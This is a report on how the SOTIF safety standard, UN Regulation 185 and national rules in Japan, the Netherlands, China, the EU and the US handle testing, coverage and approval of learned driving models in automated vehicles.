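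Developers should test each dangerous kind of scene separately, although each kind then needs thousands of test scenes. They should also test separately for needless braking, because otherwise a version that brakes for every van would pass as an improvement.

### When roads and traffic change

Evidence can also become outdated when the model hasn't changed, because the overall failure rate depends on the mix of traffic. Suppose that when someone emerges from behind a van, the car fails 2% of the time if they are on an electric scooter and 0.02% of the time if they are on foot. If scooters make up 1% of these encounters, the combined failure rate is 0.04%, which is within the limit of 0.05%. If a scooter rental company then opens in the city and their share rises to 5%, the combined rate rises to 0.12% and exceeds the limit, even though the earlier tests were correct for the old mix of traffic.

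Developers can notice this long before collisions reveal it. Among 500 such encounters, the number of scooters would rise from about 5 to about 25, while the expected number of failures would still be below one. Clause 13 monitoring should therefore track the mix of traffic as well as failures, and developers should decide in advance how large a shift calls for new tests. This works only for categories they count. If they record scooter riders as pedestrians, the change will not appear in their data.

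Some changes come from the operator. TNW reports that Waymo planned to expand to more than 20 cities in 2026, including London and Tokyo, where people drive on the left. Evidence from Phoenix about where a hidden pedestrian is likely to appear may not apply in those cities, even if the software is identical.

Rule changes can also make old tests out of date. Under California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, local emergency officials can declare a temporary zone that driverless cars must not enter and that any car already inside must leave. Driving smoothly through a street in such a zone may once have passed a test but now counts as a failure, so developers have to update the expected results of their old tests before rerunning them.

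## What regulators and engineers say is missing

ISO 21448 is a voluntary standard, and manufacturers who follow it do not have to show their evidence to a public authority. In many countries this will change from January 2027, when the first UN rules for automated driving are due to take effect. The rules call for much of the evidence that SOTIF produces, but regulators have yet to decide what to require of a system whose behaviour is learned.

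### A regulation and a template

In June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26. The two texts share a technical core but differ in legal force. A UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals (law-firm blog Inside Global Tech, 2026). The EU, Japan and South Korea use this system. A GTR is a template for a broader group that includes the United States, China and Canada. Under the procedure in NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each member should start turning the GTR into national rules or explain in writing why it cannot.

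The UN Regulation covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and small four-wheelers, according to *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks UN vehicle rules. The regulation applies to systems that can perform the whole driving task within their operational design domain (ODD), so it excludes driver assistance.

The Regulation is not in force yet. The United Nations (2026) sent the text to the contracting parties on 30 July. Unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, it will be considered adopted and would take effect immediately, at the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a period of about one month, but the treaty notice is the authoritative source. Individual countries can also opt out or postpone applying the Regulation.

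A manufacturer must have an audited safety management system, meaning the processes it uses to control safety throughout the product's life. It must also submit a safety case, prove that its test methods are credible, fit its vehicles with a data recorder and monitor them in service. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* adds that the manufacturer must report critical and significant occurrences to the authorities.

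The vehicle has to drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver. This requirement serves as an acceptance criterion but does not specify a number. Under a July 2026 proposal for the accompanying guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, manufacturers would explain how they interpret the benchmark, and no single approach would count as better than the others. In the van example, one manufacturer could claim that a careful driver passes the parked van at 33 km/h, and another could claim 22 km/h, which halves the stopping distance.

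### Coverage without a target

Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the World Forum in March that the rules rely more on management systems, safety cases and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. The rules on coverage are an example. The relevant paragraphs appear in *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, a guide from Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage.

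Paragraph 7.3.2.16(a) requires the manufacturer to explain the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage". Paragraph 7.3.2.14 calls for suitable techniques to explore the range of parameters. Assessors then check whether simulation, track tests and road tests together cover enough to support the safety case. Annex 7 allows manufacturers to measure coverage by both the scenarios they test and the driving skills the vehicle demonstrates.

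Real-world testing is one of three sources of evidence in the paragraphs of the Regulation that Foretellix quotes. These paragraphs make it hard to rely on mileage alone, because a total distance does not show which conditions the vehicle met. None of them supports Foretellix's stronger conclusion that miles driven are not evidence under the Regulation.

The quoted paragraphs set no figure for "reasonable" coverage, so the manufacturer proposes the metric and the target, and the authority decides whether to accept them. For the parked van, a manufacturer could report 100% pairwise coverage, or tests that cover 99% of encounters. An assessor who knows how little these figures show would reject both, but another might accept them. Other countries that apply the Regulation would then recognise any resulting approval.

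"Foreseeable" is one of two terms that fit learned models poorly. The safety case needs "reasonable coverage of foreseeable operating conditions and events", but area 3 in SOTIF also contains hazards that nobody foresaw. The UN rules address these unforeseen hazards mainly through monitoring after release, although they also call for scenarios that are randomly generated or derived from data.

The other is the division of situations into nominal, critical and failure. Foretellix describes a failure situation as one in which a fault, such as a broken sensor, compromises the system. A world model can lose track of a hidden pedestrian without any such fault, so the encounter is nominal until the pedestrian steps out and critical afterwards. A manufacturer that sorts its tests by these labels may look for insufficiencies only in critical situations, even though the model's error occurs in a nominal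 one.

### AI and SOTIF in the UN texts

CLEPA's *Shaping the standard*, from the European automotive suppliers' association, welcomes the rules as technology-neutral, meaning that the same duties apply whether engineers wrote the driving software by hand or trained it. But the draft GTR included a statement on the use of artificial intelligence, and CLEPA and the carmakers' association OICA submitted a clarification of it in December 2025, according to UNECE.

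SOTIF's place in the rules is less certain. In May 2025, the United Kingdom proposed defining the term in them, according to the document list in GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*. The coverage paragraphs that Foretellix quotes do not cite ISO 21448, but manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk, which is also SOTIF's central criterion.

One proposal in the guidance would confirm GB/T 43267, China's SOTIF standard, as a reference for the paragraph on a manufacturer's safety policy. The guidance is not binding, and the World Forum may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

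A separate UN paper on AI in regulated safety systems, which reached the World Forum in June 2026, also draws on ISO 21448. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Reference Document for the use of Artificial Intelligence* describes the paper as a collection of use cases, risks and examples of how to manage them. Seven of the risks apply throughout a system's life, including poor documentation, weak governance and processes that gradually drift from what the organisation intended. Others concern specification, training, data, testing and monitoring in use.

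A manufacturer can therefore use ISO 21448 to build its safety case, but complying with the standard is not enough for approval under any of these documents. This is probably sensible for learned models, because the standard leaves manufacturers so much freedom.

### Japan's concerns about end-to-end driving

In October 2026, Japan asked the UN group responsible for the rules to consider end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model performs the whole driving task from perception to decision. According to a GlobalAutoRegs summary, Japan believes these systems can respond flexibly to traffic and are cheaper to deploy because they depend less on detailed maps. But it is concerned that outsiders can see little of how the system reaches a decision, that its behaviour is hard to reproduce, and that investigators may be unable to find the root cause of an accident.

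These concerns apply more to some world models than to others. A model that predicts video or occupancy can make decisions easier to inspect than a latent model can, but only if engineers also show that the planner acted on the predictions.

Reproducibility is a problem whenever a planner samples possible futures at random. In the earlier example with 20 sampled futures, at least one shows the pedestrian in the road in only 33% of runs. If the car failed to brake and hit somebody, an investigator who reran the same scene would see it brake one time in three. Two reruns would give different results 44% of the time:

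$$2 \times 0.67 \times 0.33 \approx 0.44$$

An investigator can recreate the same 20 futures if the car stores its inputs, its software version and the starting value of its random number generator, and if the computer performs the calculations in the same way. A rule could require every automated driving system, learned or not, to make this reconstruction possible.

Finding the root cause is harder. A record of when the system was active and when it braked would not show whether the model had lost track of the pedestrian. A record of the model's internal state might show when that happened, but not why training had produced a model that loses track of people. To find out why, engineers would have to examine the training data and experiment by retraining the model with changes.

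Japan proposes that the group first identify the issues, then discuss them along with possible requirements specific to end-to-end systems, and finally consider amendments. Such requirements may conflict with the group's terms of reference, which call for performance-based, technology-neutral proposals. Regulators could avoid the conflict by regulating what they need from a system instead of how it works. For example, a rule that "the manufacturer shall be able to reproduce any braking decision of the last 30 seconds" would address one of Japan's concerns without mentioning AI.

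### A management system for AI

The Netherlands made a different proposal later that month, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs. Manufacturers would set up an AI management system alongside the systems they already need for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. It would cover data, model development, testing, control of changes and monitoring in operation. The proposal draws on ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/IEC 42001, a general standard for managing AI in organisations. Authorities would not need AI test procedures for each product, and manufacturers would not need a new approval for each model update.

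The industry had seen less need for new rules in 2023, when OICA told UN regulators that existing regulations still worked for the ways vehicles then used machine learning, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs. An expert from the International Telecommunication Union praised the practice OICA described, in which developers test and freeze a model before deploying it. Freezing keeps a model from changing on the road, but the next release can still differ from the one an authority assessed.

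#### The case for organisational rules

The strongest argument for the Dutch approach is speed. Zoox had a correction on its robotaxis nine days after its crash in Las Vegas. If every change to a prediction model needed a new six-week approval, the company would have had to keep its restrictions in place or leave a known error on the road for longer. Under such a rule, manufacturers might also save up corrections and release them together, which would make regressions harder to trace.

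Official tests are also too few to reveal rare failures. A car that fails in 1% of encounters has a 37% chance of completing 100 independent tests without a failure. If the tests are public, developers can train for them, and passing is then even weaker evidence of how the car will handle other encounters. An auditor who examines how a company collects data and checks for regressions can learn something about the scenarios that official tests leave out.

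#### The case for technical tests

An audit shows that a company has a process, but not that the process worked for the current model. Waymo monitored its fleet and reviewed each release, but still installed the predictor that led its cars to drive past stopped school buses. Its monitoring later detected the problem, which counts in favour of the process. But an independent test with a stopped school bus, repeated for every release, might have caught the error before any child was at risk.

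Tests also make it possible to compare manufacturers. In the parked van example, a test track could use a dummy that walks behind the van, waits for 2, 4, 8 or 16 seconds and steps out as the car approaches, with 20 runs for each waiting time. If the world model drops hidden people after four seconds and nothing else slows the car, the car will fail almost every run with the longer waits. The test can be run without access to the model and applies equally to systems that have no world model.

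Twenty runs without a failure would rule out only failure rates above 14%, so the test cannot replace evidence that a system meets a limit of one in 2,000. The test can reveal large, repeatable weaknesses, but finding rare ones requires the manufacturer's own data and an authority able to assess that data. Both kinds of rule are therefore needed.

The hardest question is when an update needs a new approval. Approving every retrained model would be slow, but without any new approvals, an authority's assessment would become outdated without anyone noticing. One compromise is to let the manufacturer release small updates itself, but require an outside assessment when an update changes behaviour in more than a set share of safety-critical scenes. The negative flip rate on a fixed set of scenes could be one measure of this change, but the number of changed lines of code would not be suitable.

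### Amendments until 2029

The first meeting of the second phase of UN work starts in The Hague on 7 December 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, its agenda includes end-to-end systems and "SOTIF and competent and careful driver assessments". The wider list of topics includes system updates and their thresholds, the safety case, descriptions of the ODD and remote assistance. World models are not on that list by name.

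GlobalAutoRegs reports that the group expects at least two rounds of amendments, with drafts due by January 2028 and January 2029. The original rules are expected to enter into force a year after the working party approved them in January 2026. At the same pace, requirements from the final round would apply from about January 2030. Until then, authorities will have to assess learned systems under the general duties, with help from the guidance and from implementation workshops that began in October.

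At the October session, the United Kingdom also reported that some requirements in the text have no matching assessment provision, and some assessment provisions have no matching requirement. An experienced authority can use precedent to fill such a gap for an ordinary component, but there is little precedent for world models, so a requirement without an assessment method may have no practical effect.

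The United Kingdom also examined whether a supplier could get an automated driving system approved as a separate technical unit, which a carmaker would then install. This would avoid repeated assessments for different vehicles. According to the paper, however, the requirements are hard to split, companies may withhold information from each other, and legal responsibility may be unclear. World models add a technical risk, because a model and a planner from different companies could each be correctly approved but be unsafe in combination. Approving the complete driving system as one unit avoids that risk.

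The European Commission presented research on safety performance indicators, which are meant to give warning before crashes accumulate. The researchers used SHRP2, a large American dataset of everyday driving, with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUC of 0.883, which means it rates a randomly chosen crash as riskier than a randomly chosen normal drive about 88% of the time. Time to collision had an AUC of 0.832.

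Such indicators would help to detect a planner that follows too closely or brakes too late. Like other near-miss measures, though, they would not help to detect a world model that loses track of a pedestrian who then stays behind the van. A count of people who disappear from the model's internal state without evidence that they left could reveal this failure. However, regulators could request that count only from systems that represent people in a readable form, which again raises the question of technology neutrality.

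### China, the European Union and the United States

China is moving fastest towards rules for learned driving systems. It published GB 44721-2026, its first mandatory standard for automated driving at levels 3 and 4, on 30 July 2026, and the standard takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to the online guide *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026). SESEC's *China Unveils Mandatory ADS Safety Standards, Aligning with UN Global Tech Regulation* (2026) reports that the June draft drew on the UN Global Technical Regulation and gave already approved models 13 more months to comply.

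China's GB standard combines documents with tests. An earlier draft added verification of the manufacturer's safety files and revised the confirmatory tests, according to the Institute for Global Automotive Regulatory Research's *China updated GB standard for intelligent and connected vehicle* (2026). China's representative told UN regulators that the national rules would build on the GTR with more detailed provisions.

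On 10 November, a Chinese standards committee also published six draft guides on AI in vehicles, with comments due by 10 December. One covers how to develop end-to-end models, and another covers how to test systems built on them. The other four cover data security, information security, risk management, and technical requirements and tests for AI-based driving. The guides will not be mandatory, but they address the subject that Japan has only begun to raise at the UN.

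China has also presented the UN with a method for testing whether automated vehicles obey traffic rules. It has 12 core driving tasks and 398 evaluation criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2025), and uses simulation, closed sites and public roads. This is far more specific than "reasonable coverage", and a manufacturer knows in advance what it has to pass. But even if the 398 criteria were independent random encounters, passing each once would only rule out a failure rate above 0.75%, which is 15 times the limit in the van example.

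A researcher from Tsinghua University has proposed making SOTIF part of regulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *SOTIF and ADS Driving Safety Evaluations* (2025) describes an index that rates how completely a manufacturer has found the known unsafe scenarios and how credible its verification is for the unknown ones. Regulators would raise the required level from 1.0 to 4.0 over time, much as they have with emission standards.

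The gradual approach is attractive because it lets regulators begin before anyone has solved the problem of unknown risk. But unlike a laboratory emissions test, which measures a car's exhaust, the index rates the quality of the search for unknown scenarios and cannot measure those that remain. Two cars with the same score could therefore differ widely in risk, especially if both manufacturers use their own models to help sort scenarios.

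The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already sets rules for approving the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. Inside Global Tech expects the EU to add the new UN Regulation to its approval system. The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, leaves most requirements for AI in vehicles to such sector rules, so specific duties for world models would come through vehicle law. The Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into account when it writes new vehicle rules.

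The United States has no federal safety rule for automated driving. On 31 July 2026, NHTSA opened a docket on new voluntary guidance and invited comments for a year. The 15 proposed chapters include the safety case, verification with advanced testing methods, remote assistance, work zones and improvements after deployment. None has AI or machine learning in its title, although the testing chapter could cover learned simulators. The work zone chapter would address the hazard behind two of Waymo's 2026 recalls. American regulators depend heavily on recalls. These have produced some of the best public evidence on prediction errors, but only after the errors occurred in traffic.

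### Criticisms of the standards

Engineers have criticised the SOTIF method and related standards on several grounds. ISO/PAS 8800 and the UN documents now address some of these objections, at least partly.

| Criticism | Made by | Concerns | Answer so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| A low integrity rating can make an AI component look harmless | Abbaspour and colleagues | AI components in general | Largely answered: ISO/PAS 8800 helps to derive requirements for the component, and the UN safety case covers the whole system |
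| Combinatorial tests depend on experts to choose the parameters | Patel and colleagues | Any driving function | Partial: the UN rules require a documented method, but no method guarantees a complete list |
| Learned systems may react inconsistently to similar inputs | Patel and colleagues | Machine learning in general | Partial: ISO/PAS 8800 asks for tests and an assurance argument, without a general limit on inconsistency |
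| The standards call for an analysis of training but prescribe no technique | Schmitt and colleagues | Machine learning in general | Open: the Dutch proposal and the Chinese guides could help |
| Developers lack an established way to adjust evidence from an earlier system | Betschinske and colleagues | Any system, and retrained models in particular | Open: update thresholds are on the UN list |
| No general method detects scenes outside a learned simulator's valid range | Oefinger and colleagues | World models used for testing | Open: ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover this use, and the UN rules ask for credible tests without supplying a method |

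Abbaspour and colleagues' objection is the easiest to address, because better guidance can keep teams from ending their analysis at a QM rating. But guidance cannot ensure that experts think of every parameter for combinatorial tests.

Only the last criticism in the table is specific to world models. Research on the models themselves has identified other weaknesses particular to them. For example, errors can grow during a rollout, the model can forget people who are hidden from view, and planners can exploit its optimistic predictions. That research has barely reached the committees. A regulator who reads only the criticisms of SOTIF would learn that neural networks are opaque and inconsistent, but not that someone has to test the world model on the actions its planner will choose.

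The second edition of ISO 21448 could close some of these gaps by defining hazardous behaviour, treating a model and its planner as one element where their errors interact, and stating which evidence remains valid after retraining. However, a working draft usually has to go through committee comments, a vote by national standards bodies and final approval, which often takes years. Manufacturers that apply for approval under the UN Regulation in 2027 will almost certainly have to build their safety cases on the 2022 edition.
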